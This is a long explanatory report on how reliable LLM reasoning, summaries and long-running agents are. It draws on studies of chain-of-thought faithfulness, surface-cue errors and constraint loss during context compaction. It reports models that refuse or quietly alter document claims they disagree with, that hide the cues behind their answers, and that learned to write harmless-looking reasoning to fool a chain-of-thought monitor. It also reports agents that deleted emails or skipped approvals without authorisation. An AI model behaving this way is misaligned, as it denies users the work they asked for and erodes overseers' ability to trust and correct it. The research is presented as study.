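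They also combined their measure with a planted cue. They gave the small Qwen model 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which most people had blamed the narrator. Without a cue, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested that the narrator was not at fault, the model agreed 95% of the time, and only 15% of the responses contained such a step. A hint test would classify some of these chains of thought as faithful because they mentioned the cue, even though no step in them moved the answer much.

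### Summaries that depart from their source

Much office work with LLMs consists of summarising documents. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied what models do when a document conflicts with what they have learned. The paper uses "faithful" to mean true to the document, rather than true to how the model reached its answer, but it also examined the models' reasoning.

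The researchers wrote 940 pairs of short documents in the style of an institutional report. The two documents in a pair differ only in their central claim, which agrees with the models' general knowledge or values in one and contradicts them in the other. The models' task was to summarise, so a good summary reports the claim as it stands, with or without a separate note of disagreement. The researchers then subtracted the share of good summaries for the contradicting documents from the share for the agreeing ones, so a model that reported both equally well would score zero.

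Every model with the usual safety and preference training showed a gap above zero. When the models answered directly, the gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first did not reliably narrow the gap. For one Llama model with 70 billion weights, it widened the gap from 26.1 to 40.7 points.

The content of that reasoning matters more for a manager. When GPT-4o altered a claim, its reasoning typically covered structure and style, not whether the claim was true. Someone reading it would have had no sign that the summary departed from the document. In its reasoning, Claude typically argued that the document was misinformation and then declined to report what it claimed. Zahraei and colleagues regard this second pattern as the most dangerous in practice, because the reasoning looks responsible while the model has quietly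 replaced the assigned task with another. That seems doubtful when the reader can see the reasoning. A manager who asked for a summary and read that the model considered the document unreliable would know to open the document.

The gap reported in the study includes failures that anyone would notice, such as refusals, as well as the silent changes it emphasizes. On safety-related documents, Claude refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim 1.3% of the time. One version of Tulu 3, an open model, silently reversed it 46.9% of the time. The results also depended on the style of the documents. With 328 real posts containing health misinformation, the models mostly softened the claims and almost never reversed them outright.

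Summaries of supplier offers are probably more reliable than summaries of health claims. The gap was close to zero on subjects where models had no firm view, and no model has a firm view on supplier B's delivery time. A test report with a surprising result would be riskier. Telling the model to stick to the document helped in most cases, but it made five of 15 models worse. One of the five had been reporting claims accurately and adding disclaimers, and the instruction, which ruled out disclaimers, made its summaries less accurate.

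### Is an omission the same as a false account?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute the conclusions people have drawn from hint tests. A chain of thought leaves things out because it puts a computation spread over many components, all working at once, into a single sequence of words. One that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false, since it may still describe other parts of the computation correctly.

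The researchers first reproduced the usual result with three small models and three kinds of hint. One hint attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, another placed it in a block of metadata, and the third marked it with black squares. At least 80% of the chains of thought that followed a hint counted as unfaithful because they didn't mention it. The researchers then used other tests on the chains of thought that had failed this one.

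In one test, the researchers replaced the chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed something. This happened in more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful cases in many settings, and in 60% for one combination of model and hint. They also sampled the same question many times. With the professor hint, one model mentioned the professor at least once in 16 attempts in nearly 90% of cases, and the other two did so in fewer than half. With the metadata and black-squares hints, further attempts made little difference to whether the models mentioned the hint.

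A hint can affect an answer directly or by changing the reasoning that leads to it, and Zaman and Srivastava's most interesting test measures these two effects separately. In an invented example, the hinted option has a probability of 10% when the prompt contains no hint and the model uses the reasoning it wrote without one. Adding the hint to the prompt but keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 40%, so the direct effect is 30 points. Removing the hint and substituting the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it gives a probability of 35%, so the effect through the reasoning alone is 25 points. With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear effect through the reasoning in all three small models on every task, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. Results for larger models varied more.

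So a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint may still have contributed to the answer. The paper acknowledges weaknesses in its experiments, including that the automated judge was poor at finding mentions of the hint, although stricter keyword filtering did not change the conclusions. The paper also does not claim that chains of thought are generally faithful.

The disagreement is partly about what "faithfulness" means. Barez and colleagues require a faithful account to be complete, so they count one that omits the decisive factor as unfaithful. The choice of definition matters little to the manager. Suppose the remark about the director led the model to write at length about C's price, and the paragraph about price then tipped the recommendation towards B. Zaman and Srivastava would be right that the paragraph affected the recommendation. But if the manager asked why B won and the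 answer was "price", she would still have been misled. She would also have only one chain of thought to read, so it would help her little that one of the next 15 might have mentioned the director.

### Tasks that require written steps

A stronger argument for relying on written reasoning is that models need it for some tasks. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current LLMs, the computation for each token passes through a fixed number of layers in one direction. The model can only feed an intermediate result from a late layer back into the early layers by writing it down as a token. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to go through the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, calls this the necessity to think out loud and distinguishes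 it from a tendency to do so when the task doesn't require it.

If this is right, models should often leave a hint out of their written reasoning when it is easy to use, and rarely when using it takes work. Emmons and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemini models in 2025, and Dhoot repeated the experiment in 2026 on 11 models from six families. A simple hint states the answer outright, while a complex hint hides it in a calculation. For example, the prompt might number the letters from A = 0 and give the correct option as (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so their sum is 26. Dividing 26 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which corresponds to option C.

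Dhoot used questions that each model could usually answer without help. All 11 models sometimes followed a simple hint without mentioning it, and did so more often than chance would explain. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the excess was at most 5 points, and the models that used such a hint generally wrote out the calculation.

The figure for GPT-5.5 may be too high, because an outside researcher presumably had to work from OpenAI's summaries, which can omit mentions that were in the original reasoning. Dhoot also points out that models may have ignored the complex hints because they couldn't decode them or because they didn't try to, and the experiment doesn't show which. The results do support a link between difficulty and disclosure. If a model has to write something down to use it, a reader has a good chance of seeing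 it.

This defence is least helpful for ordinary office questions. Comparing 26 with 30 and picking up on a remark that the director likes B are both easy enough for a model to do without writing anything. The defence applies better to tasks such as a weighted comparison of 40 contract terms across three suppliers, where the written steps are probably part of the derivation and an error in them would probably carry through to the result. Barez and colleagues accept that faithfulness may vary in this way and propose measuring it by task.

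The boundary also depends on the model. In another experiment, Dhoot compared how well models decoded various hints with and without written reasoning. Most needed written steps to multiply numbers of three or more digits, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Even when models could have used a hint without writing about it, they usually mentioned it. The share of unmentioned use did not exceed 30% for any combination of model and task. Dhoot doesn't know why, but suspects that models acquired the habit in training and that different training could remove it.

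### Using reasoning text that is incomplete

Korbak and colleagues consider a chain of thought useful for overseeing AI systems if it sometimes reveals a problem that the answer alone would not, even if it doesn't represent the whole derivation. They note that when models manipulate data or exploit flaws in the scoring that developers use to train them, they often write openly that they are doing so. Researchers have also found broken tests by reading models' reasoning about them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, makes a similar case in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It recommends treating the chain of thought more as a scratchpad that the model uses for memory and planning than as a story about how the model thinks.

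A scratchpad can be very useful to a manager. If it contains a line such as "C's offer gives no delivery time, assume 30 days", she learns of an important assumption and can check it against the offer in a minute. It hardly matters whether the line meets all four conditions for faithfulness. Plain inconsistencies are useful too. Barez and colleagues describe a model that first calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 cm and later adds 13 cm to the other two sides, without noting the change. The perimeter comes out right, so the model did some of the work outside the text. A careful reader could notice the discrepancy without access to the model, and would then know not to treat the written steps as how the model reached the answer.

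A worrying line in the reasoning is a good reason to look further, but finding none is a poor reason to stop. Korbak and colleagues make the same point about safety, warning that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not by itself strong evidence that a system is safe. With the supplier memo, the manager can reject B because of something she finds in the reasoning, but she needs more than reasoning that looks fine to approve it. Readers may be tempted to rely on the reasoning alone, since an explanation can raise their confidence in an answer whether or not the explanation is faithful.

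Barez and colleagues consider the more generous view that an explanation is valuable if it helps people check the answer, even if the model reached it another way. Their example is a program that diagnoses a patient by matching similar cases, then justifies the diagnosis with a textbook argument. A doctor can test that argument against the patient's symptoms. The view seems right for a single diagnosis, but the doctor cannot learn from the argument when the program will go wrong, because that depends on how it matches cases.

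### How training changes what models write down

Korbak and colleagues expected that as models become capable of more complex internal reasoning, fewer tasks would require them to write out their steps. The two models in Dhoot's experiment that multiplied long numbers without written steps fit that expectation. If this continues, the argument from necessity will apply to fewer tasks with each generation of models. Korbak and colleagues also thought, in 2025, that further breakthroughs would be needed to turn interpretability research into reliable, practical tools for overseeing LLMs.

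Training can also make a model more or less open about what influenced its answer. Dhoot tested one open model, OLMo-3, at four stages of training, using 100 questions with a wrong answer planted in the metadata. After pretraining, the initial training on large quantities of text, the model followed the hint in about one run in ten and rarely mentioned it, mostly because it rambled or produced no reasoning at all. Training on example answers nearly doubled how often the model followed the hint, but it now mentioned the hint more often than not. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, it again left the hint unmentioned more than half the time. In many of those runs, it changed a constant or dropped a minus sign so that its calculation arrived at the planted answer. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, made the model follow the hint less often but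 barely changed its rate of disclosure. This pattern may not hold for other models or other kinds of hint, but a customer cannot assume that an updated model will be as open in its reasoning as the previous version.

Korbak and colleagues warned that training models directly to write better-looking reasoning might make that reasoning a worse guide to how the models reach their decisions. They cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, also described by Barez and colleagues, in which the training reward depended partly on a monitor that read the chain of thought. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave. Someone who read only the reasoning could easily have concluded that the models' behaviour had improved.

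## Surface pattern matching and the errors it hides

An LLM is matching surface patterns when its answer is driven by a surface cue, a feature of wording or format that has no bearing on what is correct. Suppose supplier A's offer is headed "Express supply" and gives a delivery time of 34 days, but the LLM's memo states that A meets the 30-day limit. If the error disappears when the analyst shortens the heading to "Supply", the heading caused it.

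Errors have other sources too. If the memo mentions a quality certificate that appears nowhere in A's offer, the model has invented a fact. Calling the fact invented doesn't explain why the model produced it, and a surface cue may or may not be the cause. A model can also give a correct answer because its training text contained that answer many times, as with the boiling point of water. This is harmless until somebody asks a similar question that has a different answer. A model that can compare any delivery time with any limit also uses a pattern, but that pattern depends on the relevant numbers. This is legitimate generalisation, which is what customers are paying for.

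A single correct answer could come from any of these except invention, but counterfactual tests can distinguish them. Editing the heading can show whether the model relied on a surface cue, and a model that repeats a stock answer will give the same answer even when A's delivery time drops to 26 days.

### A function with misleading names

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually clean case. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, was prompted to explain a 50-line script for an animated rain effect. The script included a small function, randomNum, with two inputs named max and min. The function multiplies a random number by max, rounds down and adds min.

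Gemma stated that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9. The arithmetic gives a different range:

1. The random number is at least 0 and always below 1.
2. Multiplied by 10, it is at least 0 and below 10.
3. Rounded down, it is a whole number from 0 to 9.
4. With 2 added, it is a whole number from 2 to 11.

Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed max and min to a and b and changed nothing else, it made the mistake in one of 30. A computer returns the same numbers whatever names the programmer gives the inputs, so the names are a surface cue in the strict sense. Other names gave rates in between:

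| Names of the two inputs | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| max, min | 87% |
| upper, lower | 57% |
| range, offset | 20% |
| a, min | 17% |
| multiplier, offset | 10% |
| max, offset | 7% |
| a, b | 3% |

Gemma made the error reliably only when both names were present. The error didn't depend on the rest of the script, since the rate was 93% when Gemma saw the function alone. Asking Gemma to look for bugs lowered the rate to 43%. With a comment in the code explaining what max and min actually did, the rate was 73%, but with only 30 responses per version, the difference from 87% could be chance.

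Most functions with inputs called max and min do keep their results between the two, and whoever wrote this one may have meant it to. A model that learned to rely on such names would be right most of the time, so a user could work with it for months without noticing that it was relying on them.

Gemma's explanation correctly described the multiplication, the rounding and the addition in order, then stated a range that contradicted them. A reader who follows the steps and accepts the last line will probably miss the error, because the names lead people to expect a result "between min and max" too. To catch it, somebody has to try a number. The largest value after rounding is 9, and 9 + 2 is 11.

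### Finding cues that nobody planted

In the hint experiments on written reasoning, the researchers put a cue in the prompt themselves. Karvonen and colleagues wanted to find causes that nobody knew in advance, so they built a largely automatic four-step procedure.

The researchers sampled 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flagged behaviour that seemed unexpected and occurred at least 30% of the time. It then investigated each case by editing the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways and collecting 30 new responses to each version. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered one fixed yes-or-no question about every response, such as whether it misstated the range, which made the rates comparable. Opus 4.6 then scored how well the experiments supported each proposed explanation, and the researchers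 kept explanations that averaged at least 8 out of 10. Each investigation cost about $1.90.

The procedure looks for oddities, so it doesn't estimate how often surface cues mislead a model in ordinary use. Gemma also answered without writing out its reasoning first, and it is much weaker than the models most companies now pay for. The counts are more reliable than the explanations, which Karvonen and colleagues don't treat as ground truth and expect to be partly wrong in many cases.

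Some of their other cases are closer to office work. When asked to convert a user's code to MATLAB, a language for technical computing, one model replaced the user's data with a sine wave. It often plotted sine waves in MATLAB, but never when the target language was R or JavaScript. In another case, a small Qwen model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in four of 30 responses. Order could also affect a model's choice when an analyst pastes in three offers to compare.

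### What the model's internals added

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether tools that look inside a model would help to predict such behaviour. They turned their experiments into claims, for example that renaming max and min to a and b would change the error rate by at least 30 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original exchange and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also consult one of three tools that read activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes for each token:

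- An activation oracle is a model that answers plain-language questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activation at a chosen token.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features, each with a short label.

The score is the chance that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, Opus scored 0.814 with no tool and between 0.808 and 0.812 with one. GPT-5.5 also did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse, falling from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder.

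The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link in three. Its descriptions could also mislead. In one case, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned, because it had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers, so Opus concluded that the default setting didn't matter. Opus had leaned towards the right answer when it had only the transcript.

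The three tools did poorly, but this doesn't show that a model's internals lack the information. Karvonen and colleagues excluded methods that alter activations, because using them would come close to running the experiment Opus had to predict. They did not test circuit tracing, the kind of method that revealed how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Similar tools have helped to uncover behaviour that researchers deliberately trained into a model, but in those cases the activations contain something that plainly doesn't belong, whereas the cause with randomNum was an ordinary part of the prompt. Anyone who can edit the prompt and rerun it can settle such a question directly, so the tools matter most where no clean edit exists, and the experiment provides only indirect evidence about those cases.

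When the researchers gave other models a Qwen model's explanation of its behaviour along with the transcript, those models predicted no better than with the transcript alone. Training Qwen models on the results of thousands of investigations improved their predictions of how edits would affect their own answers, roughly to the level of Opus 4.8. But in a test with two small models, each learned to predict the other's answers as well as its own from the same data. The researchers found no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own answers, which an analyst assumes when asking it "why did you choose B?"

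### Rare ciphers and altered sums

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) gave reason to expect errors of this kind before Gemma existed. It argued that a system trained to predict internet text should do better on common tasks and common answers, even in tasks where frequency ought to be irrelevant. The researchers tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

One task was to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. For 328, GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4. Multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 is no harder but has no special use, and for the same number GPT-4 answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

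Another task was to decode sentences in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With 13 places, by far the most common version online, GPT-4 correctly recovered "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With 12 places, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," which is fluent but wrong. GPT-4's accuracy on such ciphers was 51% when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. A reader who judges answers by how natural they sound may well prefer the error when the correct answer looks odd.

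In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 published school maths problems and produced 50 versions of each, changing the names and numbers but not the steps needed to solve them. Scores still varied between sets of versions, by more than 12 percentage points for one small model, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was on the high side of the range for the altered ones. The researchers suspected that some of the originals had got into the training data. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered performance by up to 65%. In an invented example, an order is for 40 crates, five of them painted blue, and the model subtracts five. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that LLMs were trying to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data rather than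 reasoning logically.

Most of the models tested were small, and GPT-4o, one of the strongest, was almost as accurate when the names and numbers changed. This was an early hint that part of the problem would shrink as models improved.

### Newer models

Part of this problem has shrunk. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) changed the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic in seven ways, such as paraphrasing, reformatting or adding irrelevant context. The stronger of its four models performed well when the changes kept the meaning. But all four got worse under some kind of change, and the point at which they failed depended on the kind. GPT-4o mini failed on changes to the context that Gemini 2.5 Flash handled without trouble.

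*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) used a task that needs only one rule. The prompt lists statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" in random order, then asks whether one person is in front of another. An equivalent version swaps the names and reverses the relation in some statements, as in "Bob is behind Amy". GPT-4.1 was right 93% of the time on the original version. Its accuracy fell to 71% when "left" and "right" replaced "in front of" and "behind", although the logic was identical.

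GPT-5.4 did much better when it reasoned first. On lists of up to 1,024 people, it scored 77% on the original wording with reasoning switched off. With high reasoning effort, it scored 99.9% on that wording and nearly as high on the equivalent wording. At 2,048 people, even with high effort, it scored 94% on the original wording and 65% on the equivalent one, where guessing would give 50%. The longest lists also presented the statements differently, so length may not fully explain the drop. For an office, the gap between 77% and 99.9% matters more than the drop at 2,048, because two employees who use the same model at different settings can get very different reliability, and a manager who receives only the finished text can't tell which setting produced it.

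Reasoning doesn't always protect a model against typos. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated typos lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by an average of almost 15 percentage points in thinking mode, more than in standard mode. Each sample had only 100 questions.

The best-known test of 2026 began as a joke on social media. Models were asked whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. The distance is a fact rather than a matter of wording, but it acts like a surface cue because it is prominent and irrelevant to the correct answer.

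A model that answers "drive" has not necessarily taken the car into account, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out. It may just favour driving. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit reverses the right answer. In one pair, the object is either a couch, which is too heavy to carry, or a lamp. They measured how far a model's choices follow the edit with

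S = p(A) − p(R)

where p(A) is how often the model chooses the cautious option when the hidden requirement applies, and p(R) is how often it does so once the edit has removed the requirement. A model that always chooses the cautious option scores zero. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it every time it was needed, but also 18% of the time when it wasn't, for a score of 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. The human raters scored 0.87, though their ratings had also helped to select the questions, which flatters them. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better.

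The same ambiguity could easily arise in purchasing. A model that flagged a delivery problem with every offer would catch every late supplier, and a department that tested it only on late suppliers would think it was excellent.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make such mistakes because they lack the relevant knowledge. They wrote 1,145 requests for plans or calculations that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the flaw with irrelevant numbers. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the mistake in 54.8% of them. The researchers had kept the requests that made models fail, so this figure does not measure everyday performance. When asked about the underlying fact without the task, the models often answered correctly. GLM-5.1 identified the problem but went ahead anyway in 44% of its answers.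 So even if a model states a rule correctly when asked, it may not have applied that rule in a particular memo.

### Are language models only pattern matchers?

Some people take failures like these as evidence that LLMs only match patterns. *Mean Articulation Machines*, an article for a journal issue on whether AI can do strategy, makes this case. A model learns frequent patterns most strongly in training, and sampling favours probable continuations when it generates text, so the model is unlikely to produce ideas that contradict what most people have written. The article concludes that LLMs should be excellent at summaries, templates and familiar business frameworks, unreliable at deduction in unfamiliar forms, and incapable of real breakthroughs. Its example of a breakthrough is the first iPhone, which had no keyboard or removable battery when the industry considered both essential. It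 attributes much of the models' success in advanced mathematics to recombining known patterns and taking a vote among several attempts.

The argument fits both randomNum and GPT-4's trouble with rare ciphers. Its weak point is the step from frequent text to frequent ideas. A model chooses each token based on all the tokens before it, so it can reach a conclusion nobody has written down through a long series of steps, each quite likely given the previous ones. Later rounds of training also change the probabilities, so they don't depend only on frequency in the training text. McCoy and colleagues, on whom the article relies heavily, deliberately left later training out of their analysis.

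A direct counterexample has since appeared in mathematics. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had confirmed the whole proof. OpenAI had already released a solution to another famous problem, Navier-Stokes, in September.

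Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that a Lean check is much stricter than asking another LLM whether an argument looks convincing, although people still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one they care about. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two organisations that look after Lean and its main library endorsed the result as a proof of the classical Riemann hypothesis.

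Claude cannot have memorised this proof, because none existed, and a step that merely looks right would not pass a proof-checker. Someone who thinks LLMs only match patterns could still reply that a person did the original part. Alpöge did guide the search, starting from a simpler setting, but he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. They could also reply that a model can recombine patterns blindly while the checker rejects the failures. That may describe some of what happened, but it would mean that recombination plus checking can produce a breakthrough, so saying that LLMs "only" match patterns would not rule out much.

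The proof is weak evidence about answers that nobody checks, because Lean would have rejected a faulty step however plausible it looked, whereas nothing checked Gemma's range for randomNum. Newer models may well get that function right. GPT-5.4's results show how much reasoning can help, but they also show its performance falling from near-perfect to poor when the wording and length of a task change. A manager can usually assume that a human buyer who handles complicated contracts can also compare two numbers. That assumption is unsafe with an LLM, because a task may become hard for the model through a detail a person would hardly notice, such as the name of a variable or the order of a list.

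Readability doesn't help to sort good answers from bad ones either. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The theorem is still true, while Gemma's clear, orderly explanation of a one-line function was wrong.

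## Forgetting and contextual drift in long tasks

Suppose the purchase involves too much material for a single prompt, so the analyst uses an LLM agent, a model that works in a loop with tools such as file search. Over a week, the agent reads the three offers, the draft contracts and two years of correspondence, keeps a comparison table and writes the recommendation. The analyst stated the 30-day rule on Monday, but Friday's memo recommends supplier A, which needs 34 days.

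The cause may be forgetting, meaning that the rule was missing from the text the model worked from on Friday, or was there but had no effect. It may also be contextual drift, in which the work gradually moves away from the instructions. On Tuesday the agent enters A's delivery time as "about a month", on Wednesday it marks A as acceptable on delivery, and from Thursday it compares only prices. The rule could have been in the context window all week, and the agent might have quoted it correctly if the analyst had asked. In practice the two overlap, because an agent that has lost a rule has less to keep it from drifting.

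The vendor may also have replaced the model partway through a long task. People sometimes call this drift too, but it doesn't depend on the length of the session. If a short prompt from last month now gets clearly different answers in several new sessions, the model or its settings have probably changed.

### What reaches the model

A chat does not change the model's weights, so a new chat starts with nothing from the old one. If the analyst opens a new chat on Tuesday, the model won't have the 30-day rule unless the analyst pastes it in or the product supplies it. Products with a memory feature store notes or past conversations outside the model and insert some of them into later prompts. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) mentions tools that keep bug fixes and general constraints in separate files for this purpose. Such a note helps only if the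 software saved the rule, retrieves it when it is needed and has the current version. A note from last year's purchase, with a 45-day limit, could do more harm than no note.

Within one session, a model can work only with what fits in its context window. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) lists windows of about a million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and 400,000 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Three offers would take up a small part of any of these. But an agent also fills the window with file contents, search results and its own notes, and on two of the paper's benchmarks a single run produces several hundred thousand tokens on average. When the window is nearly full, the software has to drop or shorten some of this material.

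### Text that fits but goes unused

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models made less use of information in the middle of a long input than of information near either end. The models it tested are now outdated, but newer models show the same pattern. *General Decision Models* (2026) grouped answers by the position of the one supporting sentence in texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 were both least accurate when that sentence was near the middle.

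Document length affects performance separately from where the relevant information appears. In *XL-DocBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 all did worse on longer documents. The first two have context windows about eight times the size of DeepSeek's, so text being cut off at the limit can't fully explain the decline. The models also have to ignore irrelevant pages and keep track of the relevant ones. *WildTrace* (2026) found that the best systems declined gradually as documents grew, and that some recovered slightly at certain lengths.

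Task difficulty probably matters as much as input length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, among others, mostly on inputs of 128,000 tokens. Several models did well on the basic tasks, but scores fell sharply on harder ones. An analyst who checks that the agent can find one clause in a long contract has learned little about whether it can compare 40 clauses across three contracts.

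*Staying on Task* (2026) used a stricter standard, counting a document only if every required item was right. At the longest setting, the models received about 65,000 tokens and had to produce about 61,000. The best of the seven main models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, completed 41 of 240 documents (17.1%) without an error, and four models completed none. All seven ran with reasoning off or at its lowest level, so these figures don't apply to the strongest products at their best settings. The standard is still realistic, because two wrong delivery times in a table of 400 entries can lead to the wrong purchase.

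### What a summary leaves out

Compaction replaces earlier parts of a long session with a shorter summary so that work can continue. In the common form that Salle and colleagues describe, the software prompts the model to summarise its work so far when the token count reaches a threshold, often 90% to 95% of the context window. It then starts a new context with the summary and an instruction to carry on. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes such a summary as a prediction of what the session will need later. For example, a model writing a summary on Wednesday has to predict whether Friday's work will require the 30-day limit.

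When an agent's context is compacted into a summary, the summary can keep the task but omit its conditions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, the researchers prompted it to continue without authorising any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had omitted the instruction. When the researchers restated the instruction after compaction, the number fell to 13, so the agent sometimes broke the rule even when it was in the context.

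Wang and colleagues also planted constraints in histories of about 100,000 tokens, and the compaction methods kept 17% of them on average. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on longer histories, kept between 6.7% and 98%, depending on the setting. Some of these histories were very artificial. In the chat scenario, each one joined more than 100 separate conversations, usually with the constraint in the first message, so a model could reasonably assume that the constraint applied only to a conversation that had long since ended. But no method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints that people had actually written into software requests.

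Salle and colleagues used stronger models and more realistic work. In one benchmark, the agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy. Three rules forbid it to copy the original, use the internet or submit anything derived from the original. The average summary by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's lacked 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6's lacked 0.51. The request for a summary had explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. (Some agents did cheat, but they had started before the first compaction, so the lost rules don't explain it.)

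The models with million-token windows scored about the same no matter how early the software compacted their work. They could recover the state of the program by rereading their files, but the rules existed only in the conversation. A department that judged an agent by its finished work could therefore fail to notice that the agent had lost the rules.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) distinguishes the effect of summarising from the effect of losing content. Agents never overstepped their limits when the summary kept the constraints, but overstepped them 87% of the time when it left them out. In one case, the summary kept the goal of restoring a service and the version to restore, but omitted the requirement to wait for the release owner's approval.

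Good compaction may even help agents complete tasks. *You don't need long context* (2026) restricted agents to small windows and compacted their work often. GPT-5.6 Sol matched or beat its baseline at every setting. Claude Opus 4.5 nearly always improved, by up to 5.6 percentage points on one set of tasks, and lost 1.2 points only at the tightest setting. These figures measure task completion, which also held steady in Salle and colleagues' study while rules disappeared. Wang and colleagues found that a small model could keep over 90% of constraints by copying them from the user's messages into a separate list. So the loss comes largely from how current software summarises, and developers can reduce it.

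### Does the 30-day rule survive six compactions?

Suppose each compaction keeps the 30-day rule with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that it survives six is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

and in about one session in four the rule would be gone by Friday. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same reasoning for the steps of a long task. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of having made no mistake falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For p = 0.95 and s = 0.5, this gives 13.5, so after 14 compactions the rule would more likely be lost than kept.

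Six compactions is a plausible number for a week's work. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, the GPT models compacted an average of 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold and 0.7 to 2.0 times at the highest.

The figure of 0.95 is an assumption, but they also measured something comparable. They took 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, extracted 269 constraints and checked which ones appeared in the next summary. If losses were independent, their rates would imply the following:

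| Constraint | Kept by one compaction | Kept by six |
|---|---|---|
| The 30-day rule, as assumed | 95% | 74% |
| What to build | 93.8% | 68% |
| All constraints together | 81% | 28% |
| How to work | 64.1% | 7% |

The 30-day rule describes an acceptable result, so it most resembles the constraints on what to build, and 0.95 may be only slightly too high. An instruction such as "don't contact the suppliers" is more like the constraints that fared worst.

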